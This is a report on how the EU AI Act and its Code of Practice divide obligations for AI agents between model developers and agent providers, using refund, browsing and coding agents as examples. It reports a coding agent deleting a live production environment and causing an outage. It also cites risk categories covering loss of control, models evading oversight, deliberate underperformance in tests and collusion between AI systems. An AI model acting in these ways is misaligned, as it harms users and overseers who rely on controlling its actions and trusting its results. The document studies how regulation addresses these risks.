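# How the EU AI Act divides obligations for AI agents between model providers and agent providers

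## Models, systems and agents in the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. It covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market. An amending law of July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed some of the Act's rules and rewrote others.

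The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are working products, and for general-purpose AI models, the large trained models that many of those products run on, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions through tools with limited human involvement. For example, it can book a flight as well as suggest one. Most agents contain a general-purpose model, so one agent can create duties for two companies, the one that made the model and the one that built the agent. A model developer that sells its own agent has both sets of duties.

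### Why there are two sets of rules

In 2021, the European Commission proposed a law that sorted AI by risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, lists three categories in that proposal: unacceptable, high and limited risk. The final law kept this approach, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people for loans. The third carries transparency duties. Most AI falls into the fourth level, minimal or no risk, which the Act leaves largely unregulated.

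A system's place in these classes depends mainly on its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use for which the provider intends the system, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This test works well for a product with a definite job but badly for a large language model, which can draft a poem, grade an essay or rank job applicants, and whose developer often does not know which of these a customer intends.

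ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. According to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), the arrival of such large general-purpose models led lawmakers to add a regime for them alongside the original one for systems. The new chapter classifies models by capability, using the amount of computation in their training as a proxy. The result is a chain of three roles: the model provider, the system provider and the user of the system.

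Neither the Act's rules for models nor its rules for systems were written with agents in mind. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act tacitly assumes a product with clear boundaries, a stable risk profile and a settled division of roles among the people responsible for it. An agent that picks its own steps and tools fits the first two assumptions poorly. Whether the third holds depends on how the Act's definitions apply to the parts of an actual agent.

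### Who is who in one agent

Suppose an online shop wants to automate its refunds. Company A has trained a large language model and sells access to it. Company B writes the surrounding software, called scaffolding, which connects the model to order records, a payment service and e-mail. The scaffolding lets the model work in a loop: read the complaint, look up the order, decide, pay the money back, and write to the customer. B sells the finished agent under its own brand, and the shop switches it on.

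Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the Act, which defines its terms in Article 3.

A's language model is a **general-purpose AI model** because it "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products (Article 3(63)). A is its **provider** because A developed it and put it on the market under its own name. A company that has someone else develop a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name is also a provider. In both cases, the company is a provider whether or not customers pay.

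A's model may also be a **model with systemic risk**, the class for the most advanced capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers. A must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. Meyers and colleagues, whose paper had support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, doubt that training computation is a sufficient or even necessary measure of risk, since developers can now get strong results from smaller specialised models. However, the Commission's power to designate models suggests that lawmakers did not rely on training computation alone.

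B's refund agent is an **AI system**, which Article 3(1) defines as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, including decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Paying out money clearly does so. B is the provider of this system and, because the system integrates a model, also a **downstream provider**. Article 3(68) applies that term to any provider of a system that integrates a model, whether the model is its own or another company's. If A sold its own refund agent, A would be both the model provider and a downstream provider.

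The shop is the **deployer** because it uses the system under its own authority in the course of business. Its customers have no duties under the Act. A private person who used an agent for personal errands would have none either, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

Now suppose B sells the same scaffolding as an assistant for any office task, such as refunds, travel or research. It would then be a **general-purpose AI system**, meaning a system that builds on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes (Article 3(66)). Despite the similar name, the rules for systems apply to it, but its intended purpose is hard to define. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude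 high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising suggests otherwise. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But if the Commission keeps this reading, a provider takes a larger legal risk by marketing an agent for everything than by marketing one for refunds.

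The roles can also shift after a sale. Under Article 25(1), a deployer or other third party can take on a provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, by substantially modifying one, or by changing the purpose of a system that is not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The shop would do the last of these if it used its refund agent to decide which customers were creditworthy. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

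### What the Commission has said about agents

The Act does not define "agent", and the European Commission's view is that it does not need to. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the law, the Commission says that an agent "typically" contains at least a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface and the Act counts an interface as part of a system. The Act's rules for models and its rules for systems then both apply. Autonomy and tool use make a model useful in agents, but the Commission adds that they can also be decisive when it considers designating the model as one with systemic risk, which brings the developer heavier duties.

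Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) reach the same result in *AI Agents Under EU Law* by going through the definition of an AI system clause by clause. They find that an agent meets every element, and they think lawmakers deliberately left agents undefined because they wanted to regulate functions rather than particular software designs. In their account, an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, the model and the agent, each with its own provider.

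Meyers and colleagues, however, hold that agentic AI does not fit neatly into either "high-risk AI system" or "general-purpose AI model", and that much of the risk comes from choices made at deployment. This is compatible with classing agents as AI systems. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most agents are AI systems but need not be high-risk, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. For example, Nannini and colleagues list customer-service agents that process refunds, such as B's, under the transparency rules, and move them to the high-risk class only if they feed into credit or insurance decisions.

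Keeping a person in the loop would not change that classification. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight once a system is classed as high-risk.

The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", a phrase Nannini and colleagues quoted in April 2026. Its answer now gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems, so the Commission has evidently revised it since then and kept the caveat.

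The European Commission has said a little more about agents since July 2026, mostly in passing. In a communication of 20 July, it issued guidelines on the transparency duties in Article 50 (European Commission, 2026). The guidelines name agents alongside chatbots as examples of interactive systems, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide for developers. In B's case, this means the shop's customers must be able to tell that they are writing to a machine.

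Asked in September about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission also said the duties on advanced models apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The text of the Act gives this claim mixed support. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before that point. The exclusion matters in practice because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported models that reached real systems during tests. Gianmarco Gori,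 a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the regulator's powers apply to models still in testing. The Commission's statement concerns models, so it does not help a company like B to work out its own duties.

The latest step came on 16 November 2026, when the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, held its second meeting. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* records that members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, two subjects on which the Commission may want advice. Asking for advice is an early stage of policy, and none of these steps provides guidance on agents as such, so companies still have to work from the definitions and general duties.

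### The duties and their dates

Five parts of the Act matter most for an agent. The dates take account of the 2026 amendment.

| Part of the Act | What it requires | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | No prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation | Providers and deployers of any AI system | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the new ban on non-consensual sexual imagery and child abuse material |
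| Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking or labelling certain AI-generated content | Providers and deployers of the systems concerned | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by certain systems already on the market |
| Chapter III | Safety and quality requirements for high-risk systems | Mainly the system's provider, with some duties for deployers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
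| Article 53 | Technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | Providers of all general-purpose models, with partial relief for open-source ones | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 55 | Assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |

At present, the heavier rules for an ordinary agent, such as the refund agent, fall on the company that made the model. B must observe the prohibitions and the transparency rules, and take some steps to train its staff under Article 4. The requirements in Chapter III do not cover B, and would not yet apply even if they did. A has had to meet its obligations for the model since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

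Article 53 also creates the main link between the two companies by requiring A to give B enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet B's own obligations, though A may protect its trade secrets. Meyers and colleagues point out that, where a model carries no systemic risk, the Act does not require its provider and downstream companies to tell each other about serious incidents after the sale. A may therefore never hear about some of the failures B sees in its agents, and B may not learn of a weakness in the model that A knows about but B cannot detect from outside.

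The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for AI, supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems. In each member state, a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, supervises most other AI systems. The 2026 amendment changed how supervision is divided between the AI Office and these authorities.

Suppose, finally, that A releases its own refund agent, built on the same model as B's, with the same tools and for the same shops. Both companies are downstream providers under the Act, but A is also responsible for the model, knows how it was trained, and may face a different regulator. Does A have obligations for its agent that B does not have for its own, and if so, do they apply to the agent or only to the model?

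## The Code of Practice: how far a model provider must look into agents

For models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives the provider four duties on top of the documentation and copyright duties that apply to models in general. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
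- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The second duty applies to agents because running a model inside an agent is one way of using it. But the Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. If B's refund agent pays the wrong customers, B and the shop have a problem, but it isn't systemic. If the same model, running in a similar loop, could break into the networks of many banks, A would have to address that risk under Article 55.

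The article does not specify how much testing is enough or whose agents count. These details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted.

### What signing the Code changes

The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not give a company a "presumption of conformity", although some accounts say it does. In EU product law, this presumption means authorities treat a product as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Article 55(2) reserves it for European harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, which is a weaker benefit.

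The 2026 amendment did not change Article 55, and it confirmed this reading. According to its recital 41, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The original EU AI Act let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. The amendment removed that power from Article 56(6), and the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have found this code adequate.

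A company that signs and follows the Code has an accepted way to show that it complies. A company that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission judges whether they are. According to the Code's opening objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could in principle find that a signatory had carried out every measure and still fallen short of Article 55. Departing from one measure does not in itself breach the Act. The word "will" in the Code marks a commitment by the signatories, which the Act backs only indirectly.

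The Code probably also matters to developers that haven't signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The AI Office is unlikely to ignore the chapter when judging a non-signatory's methods.

In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter concerns only some of the signatories, because companies with no plans for a model with systemic risk can choose whether to sign it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing. For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fully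 implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

### Identifying the risks

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. Before release, it also carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Lighter tests continue throughout the model's life at trigger points the signatory chooses. One possible trigger is a change in the model's "affordances", such as its access to tools.

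The preamble sets the outer limit of what the developer must consider. The chapter is for providers of models and "not AI systems", but signatories accept that their assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture" and other software that may contain the model. This wording does not distinguish the developer's own agent from a customer's, but A can foresee its own agent in detail, because A designed it, and may know B's only in outline.

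Four risks are always part of the assessment:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It analyses where each risk might come from, and this part of the Code covers agents in detail.

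Appendix 1.3.1 lists capabilities of the model itself, such as operating autonomously, planning over long periods, evading human oversight, and using tools (including "computer use", in which a model operates ordinary software). A model has these capabilities regardless of who builds an agent around it.

Appendix 1.3.3 covers the model's surroundings, such as its access to tools, the level of human oversight, its interactions with other AI systems and the number of people who use it. These can differ between agents. A might require a user to approve every purchase, while a customer lets the same model spend money unsupervised. The appendix applies equally to both arrangements. Its count of users expressly includes people who use the model through an AI system, so B's users count towards the reach of A's model.

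### Testing with realistic scaffolding

The most specific rule about agents is in Appendix 3.2, on evaluation. It requires state-of-the-art "elicitation" (bringing out a model's full abilities), for example by adapting the scaffolding, tools and computing power available during the test. A model that fails a hacking task as a plain chatbot may succeed once it has a terminal, a memory and time for repeated attempts. Testers must also limit the risk that the model deliberately performs below its ability.

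The developer has to meet two minimum standards. It must match the skill of the malicious users relevant to the risk, such as a criminal group that writes its own scaffolding. It must also match the context in which it expects people to use the model, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Two groups of integrations inform that second standard:

- integrations "planned or considered for the model";
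- integrations in current use with similar models, if the developer knows about them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model.

The treatment of the developer's own agent and a customer's agent begins to differ here. A's own agent is always in the first group, while B's will usually be in the second, where A's duty depends on what A knows. If B shares its plans before the model is released, its agent arguably moves into the first group, since the appendix does not specify whose plans count. "Similar models" can include competitors' models, so A must also take account of agents it knows other companies have built on a rival's model.

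Neither group includes kinds of agent that nobody has yet built or planned. A might still discover the danger, because Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but the Code does not require A to build and test that particular agent.

The word "equivalent" limits the work, because A does not need a copy of every customer's software. One test agent with a terminal and web access could stand in for many coding products. It is less clear when A can "exclude" a use. A technical block would presumably be enough, but a ban in the terms of service seems much weaker, especially if A cannot detect breaches. Under the preamble, signatories are to interpret the measures in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which supports a strict reading.

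Outside evaluators must normally also test the model, to the same standard of elicitation. A signatory can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory starts looking for evaluators early enough and finds none who are qualified.

### Deciding on release and choosing safeguards

The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it must define measurable tiers for each of the four fixed risks, based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer can also base the tiers on other factors, such as the model's tendencies. It must leave a safety margin for what the tests may have missed and for improvements after the assessment, which could include better scaffolding from a customer.

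A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This decision covers the whole model, so the Code has no separate approval for A's agent or B's. If the risks are too high, A can withhold or withdraw the model, or restrict access through its licences, which could cut off B's agent as well.

Some developers' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company might proceed because a competitor is releasing potentially unsafe systems. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that these clauses are only for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

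The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report setting out its reasoning, normally by the time of release. The report must explain the developer's assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into systems, and how uncertain those assumptions are. A separate file, which the AI Office can request, describes actual integrations in detail, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of them. A can hardly claim to be unaware of how its own agent integrates the model, but it may know little about B's agent beyond what B has told it.

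Measure 5.1 requires the developer to implement "appropriate" safeguards, taking into account how it releases and distributes the model. Its eight examples include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests and limiting early access to vetted users. The seventh covers techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identification, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. This example does not depend on who owns the agents, and the word "ecosystems" suggests that the drafters also had other companies' agents in mind.

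### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 distinguishes most sharply between the model developer's own agents and everyone else's. All signatories must carry out "appropriate" monitoring of a model once it is on the market. If they provide or deploy AI systems that contain their own model, this monitoring must "include monitoring the model as part of these AI systems". The Code has no equivalent rule for a customer's system.

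For customers' agents, the developer must consider a list of possible methods but need not use any particular one. The list includes user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, watching public forums and code repositories, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. The developer could also collect information about breaches of its terms of use. If A serves the model from its own computers, it may be able to analyse the traffic, but for a model that anyone can download, it would have to rely more on reports and public sources.

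The word "deploy" extends the rule to agents that the developer uses but does not sell. Once A's model is on the market, A must also monitor it inside the coding agent that A's own engineers use. The wording is less clear about corporate groups, because it covers systems that "Signatories themselves" provide or deploy. If a sister company sells the agent, A could argue that the rule does not apply. That argument is hard to reconcile with the Code's instruction to read its measures by their purpose, but the text does not rule it out.

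In its help-desk answer on agents, the European Commission cites Measure 5.1 and passages from the three appendices as examples of where the Code deals with agentic use. It does not mention Measure 3.5, which contains the clearest difference in the chapter between a developer's own agent and a customer's.

### A browsing agent and an API on the same day

Suppose A's new model has systemic risk. A launches a browsing agent that reads web pages, fills in forms and makes purchases for users. On the same day, it opens an application programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the rules for model providers says that both are ways of placing the model on the market. A can cover both in one assessment and one Model Report, but the content for the agent differs from the content for the API.

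| | A's browsing agent | Customers' agents that use the API |
|---|---|---|
| Expected use in tests | Scaffolding and tools equivalent to those of the planned product | Scaffolding and tools equivalent to those of other planned integrations, and of known agents on similar models unless A can exclude such use |
| Malicious use in tests | Elicitation to match relevant attackers who use the agent | Elicitation to match relevant attackers who write their own scaffolding |
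| Monitoring after release | The model as part of the agent | Appropriate monitoring, with methods of A's choice |
| Later changes that undermine the case for release | A finishes a new assessment before it releases the change | A updates its report within a reasonable time after it learns of the change |

To test the browsing agent, A would give the model similar browser controls, memory and permissions, and set it tasks related to the four fixed risks. For example, testers could check whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in a mock company website, or persuade people over a series of messages. They would not need to check whether it books the right hotel, because that has nothing to do with systemic risk.

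A probably has to run a wider set of tests for the API. It may know that some customers run coding agents with terminal access on its previous model, and that others have several agents working together. Unless A can exclude such uses of the new model, it has to test with equivalent set-ups. It also cannot rely on safeguards that exist only in its own product. Requiring users of the browsing agent to confirm each payment may help to justify releasing the agent, but an API customer can leave that step out. A would then need protection in the model or the API itself, for example by filtering requests or by opening access to vetted customers first.

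These tests would barely cover B's refund agent, because paying refunds adds little to any of the four risks unless the payment tools give the model an ability that A had not considered.

After release, A must monitor what the model does inside the browsing agent. As the agent's operator, A could see which pages the model opened, which forms it submitted and when users stopped it. For API customers, A might see the requests and the model's answers, including any instruction to use a tool. It might not see whether the customer's software carried out that instruction, or whether an employee had to approve it first. The AI Office seems to want developers to use such data. At the July meeting, it explained how analysing real-world use can support monitoring and supplement pre-release tests.

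Suppose that three months later, A lets its agent control the user's whole computer. If the new tool materially undermines A's reasons for considering the model safe enough, A has to update its Model Report. Under Measure 7.6, a developer that deliberately changes its model must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. The Code's definition of a model includes "versions with access to different tools", so this rule plausibly covers the new tool. If an API customer adds the same feature, A cannot assess it in advance unless told about it, and only has to update its report within a reasonable time after finding out.

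The customer has none of these duties under Article 55 or the Code. If it sold an identical browsing agent, it would not have to test it for systemic risk or monitor it under Measure 3.5. A has these duties for its own agent because it made the model. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act leaves misuse risks to model providers, while companies that build agents face only general cybersecurity requirements.

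### Is the Code too vague about agents?

Gardhouse and Oueslati, who work on EU policy at the non-profit The Future Society, think the duties for these models are too vague about agents. They want the AI Office to explain what a developer must do about "foreseeable" integration into agents, and which safeguards against loss of control would be adequate. They also ask who should deal with risks that arise only when agents interact.

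The criticism about foreseeability is partly right. The Code's glossary does not define the term, and two developers could reasonably disagree about which future agents to consider. Appendix 3.2 gives more concrete criteria for testing, however, because a developer can usually tell whether it has planned an integration or knows of one. The uncertainty is greater when the developer identifies risks and chooses safeguards, because it has little more than the preamble and the list of risk sources to guide it.

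Criteria based on knowledge could discourage a developer from asking what its customers are building. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. But the Code limits how far a developer can benefit from ignorance. Signatories must gather information beyond their own model, for example through market analysis, forecasts or interviews, and keep monitoring after release. Under the preamble, they should also take current adoption trends into account. A developer would have trouble showing that its research was adequate if it had never heard of coding agents, but it would have a better excuse for not knowing about an unusual agent at a small customer.

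The Code lists safeguards for agents without requiring them, but the same is true of all eight examples in Measure 5.1, including basic ones such as filtering. Signatories commit to "appropriate" safeguards, which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. If A could not make the risk acceptable without a monitoring tool for agents, it would have to use one or hold back the model.

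There are good reasons for this flexibility. The drafters describe AI safety as an evolving field and want developers to be free to use better methods when they find them. A communication protocol for agents works only if other companies adopt it, so one developer could not fulfil such a requirement alone. A mandatory list from July 2025 would have covered only the safeguards known then, whereas the Code often calls for signatories to keep up with the state of the art.

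The drawback is that the developer makes the first judgement about its own product. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that wide discretion for providers, together with industry's role in setting standards, could weaken the limits on agents. Outside evaluators and the AI Office's access to the Model Report provide some check. But an official who disagrees with a developer cannot cite an agreed minimum for agents, and has to argue from general terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art".

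The case for flexibility is weakest for interactions between agents, because more freedom in choosing methods does not help when it is unclear who has to use them. The Code lists several sources of risk from these interactions, including collusion between AI systems and failures of coordination. But it does not specify how to test for them or, as Gardhouse and Oueslati note, whether model providers are responsible for reducing them. Suppose that two agents, built on different developers' models, together cause harm that neither would have caused alone. Each developer could blame the other's model, and neither may have the records needed to work out what happened.

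Official work in 2026 has so far focused on related questions. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave a detailed interpretation of Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It includes a checklist for allocating those roles but does not cover the measures on scaffolding, monitoring or safeguards for agents. The AI Office has also reported on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Signatories discussed risk forecasting and harmful manipulation at an earlier taskforce meeting, according to the CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

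A call for tenders on technical assistance may help more directly, because the AI Office has set aside one lot for evaluating the safety and security of agents. That could produce better tests and perhaps a common view of what realistic scaffolding involves. The AI Office would still have to decide for itself how far a developer must foresee its customers' agents, since that is a legal question.

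## Two coding agents on the same model, one sold by the model's developer

Anthropic develops the Claude models and also sells Claude Code, an agent that uses them to write software. A programmer describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent reads the existing code, edits files, runs commands, tests the result and tries again if the test fails. Amazon sells a similar agent, Kiro, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models when it came out in July 2025. Amazon has invested in Anthropic but does not own it, so this section treats Kiro as an agent sold by a customer of the model's developer.

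Kiro has since offered other models too, and both companies change their line-ups often. For comparison, suppose that both agents run the same version of Claude and that this version is a model with systemic risk. Both have a terminal for running commands, access to files, a web browser and a connection to a repository, where a team keeps its shared code. The users are programmers at ordinary European companies. Any remaining legal difference must come from who made the model.

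### Why neither agent is normally high-risk

A system can become high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, or its provider can intend it for one of the eight areas in Annex III of the Act, such as education or the administration of justice. Writing software is not one of those areas. In their table of common agents, Nannini and colleagues list only Article 50 and possibly the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, for coding agents. They list recruitment agents as high-risk, although these usually have much the same technical design.

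The programs that an agent writes do not change its class. If a programmer uses Kiro to build software that ranks job applicants, that software may well be high-risk, but Kiro is still a coding tool. If the programmer instead gave Kiro a folder of CVs and told it to rank them, Kiro itself would be doing the high-risk work.

An agent with a terminal can do many office tasks of this kind, so the Commission's draft guidelines on broadly marketed systems matter to both providers. A company that sells its agent only for software development has a good argument that these guidelines do not apply to the agent. The argument is weaker if the company advertises the same agent for any job on a computer.

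Coding agents that run live services come closer to being high-risk, since Annex III includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure. Under the amended Article 3(14), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, a component has a "safety function" only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A tool for writing and installing software has no such purpose. But the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so a company that built an agent into the controls of a data centre would have to reassess whether it was a safety component.

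A failure does not by itself change how an agent is classified, however much damage it causes. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an incident in December 2025 in which Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon blamed badly configured access permissions. Whichever account is right, the classification depends first on what the provider intends the agent for.

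### Staff training and prohibited practices

Article 4 requires companies to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Before the 2026 amendment, companies had to ensure, as best they could, that staff had a sufficient level of it. They no longer need to guarantee any particular level. Anthropic must support AI literacy among the people who operate Claude Code on its behalf, and Amazon among those who operate Kiro. The programmers' employer, as the deployer, must do so for the programmers.

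Article 5 bans certain practices for everyone. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to engage in most of them, such as social scoring or exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The new bans on sexual imagery and child abuse material are more relevant to the argument about misuse below. Neither article depends on who made the model.

### What the transparency rules require of a coding agent

Article 50 is the main source of duties for both agents as products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover agents in some detail. The Commission approved the text on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready, as its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains. The Commission's official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers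 and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now offers translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

#### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50(1) requires the provider of a system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they know it is AI. The guidelines list coding agents among these systems. Code auto-completion, which only suggests the rest of a line, is not covered.

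An exception applies where it is obvious that the user is interacting with an AI. One of the European Commission's examples is a code assistant "available only to professional developers", who have no reason to expect a human. Claude Code and Kiro seem to fit this example, except that students and hobbyists can use them too. The Commission wants the exception read narrowly and rules it out where the general public, including vulnerable people, may have access. Relying on it would be risky for either company, especially as a short notice at the start of a session is easy to add.

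Under the guidelines, an agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps after that first notice, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports its results. For a coding agent, a message that an AI agent wants permission to run a command would probably be enough, but a generic reference to an "assistant" or a sentence in the terms of service would not be.

Disclosure is harder when the agent deals with people other than its user. Suppose a programmer tells the agent to fix a bug in a public software project. The agent posts its proposed change, a volunteer maintainer asks a question, and the agent replies. The volunteer never chose to use Claude Code or Kiro and may well think they are writing to a person. In the Commission's view, the agent must then disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot predict when such contact will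 happen, it should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

The requirement to name the person behind the agent goes further than Article 50(1), which only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission justifies the requirement by the need for accountability when someone delegates authority to an agent. A provider could contest this reading of Article 50(1) in court, and its argument would be the same whether or not it had made the model.

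The duty does not apply if the programmer properly reviews the reply and sends it personally, because the volunteer is then not interacting directly with the agent. Being able to review the reply is not enough. The duty also does not cover requests that the agent sends to other programs, as long as the results are not meant to reach a person.

Claude Code has by default credited Claude as a co-author of the changes it saves to a repository, though users can turn this off. The credit helps, but a volunteer could easily miss it, and a notice that people easily overlook is not enough under the guidelines. The provider must also keep people informed throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. A provider that lets users remove the only notice would find it hard to show that it does so.

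#### Marking what the agent writes

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form and to provide a way to detect the mark. The European Commission exempts a coding agent's most important output, source code, including any ordinary-language comments that are an integral part of it. It also exempts configuration files and database queries. The agent's intermediate reasoning and web requests need no mark either.

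But coding agents also write text for people, such as summaries, manuals and reports on what they have changed. The guidelines give AI-generated summaries as an example of text that needs marking. A separate exception may cover internal documents. It applies to strictly technical output for a limited, predefined group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations, as long as safeguards keep the output there. A manual for the customers of the programmer's employer would not qualify.

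It is not always clear whether the exclusion for source code covers a file. For example, many projects have an introductory page written in a markup language, a simple code for headings and links. The exclusion covers markup languages only when the content is for a computer to interpret, compile or execute. An introductory page is for people to read, so it is safer to mark it.

Here the two companies have the same duty but different means of meeting it. One way to mark text is with a watermark, which slightly shifts the model's word choices in a pattern that software can recognise. Whoever runs the model has to apply it as the text is generated. The Commission notes that a provider building on its own model can put its transparency measures in the model, so Anthropic could mark Claude's text once and use the result in Claude Code. Amazon may rely on such a mark if it is good enough, but it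 remains responsible for showing that Kiro complies. If Anthropic supplied no mark, Amazon would need another method, such as adding information to the files or keeping a record that people could check a text against.

Article 50 applies to systems, so it does not oblige Anthropic to help. The Commission only encourages model providers to take measures that make compliance easier for their customers. For a model with systemic risk, marking may be part of the safeguards under Article 55 "where appropriate", so Amazon has no firm claim to it.

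Both products were on the market before August 2026, so the later deadline of 2 December applied to their marking duty. The maximum fine for both is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the maximum is whichever is lower. A start-up selling a coding agent built on Claude would therefore face a smaller maximum fine than Anthropic or Amazon because of its size, not because it uses another company's model.

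### Recital 97 and the developer's double role

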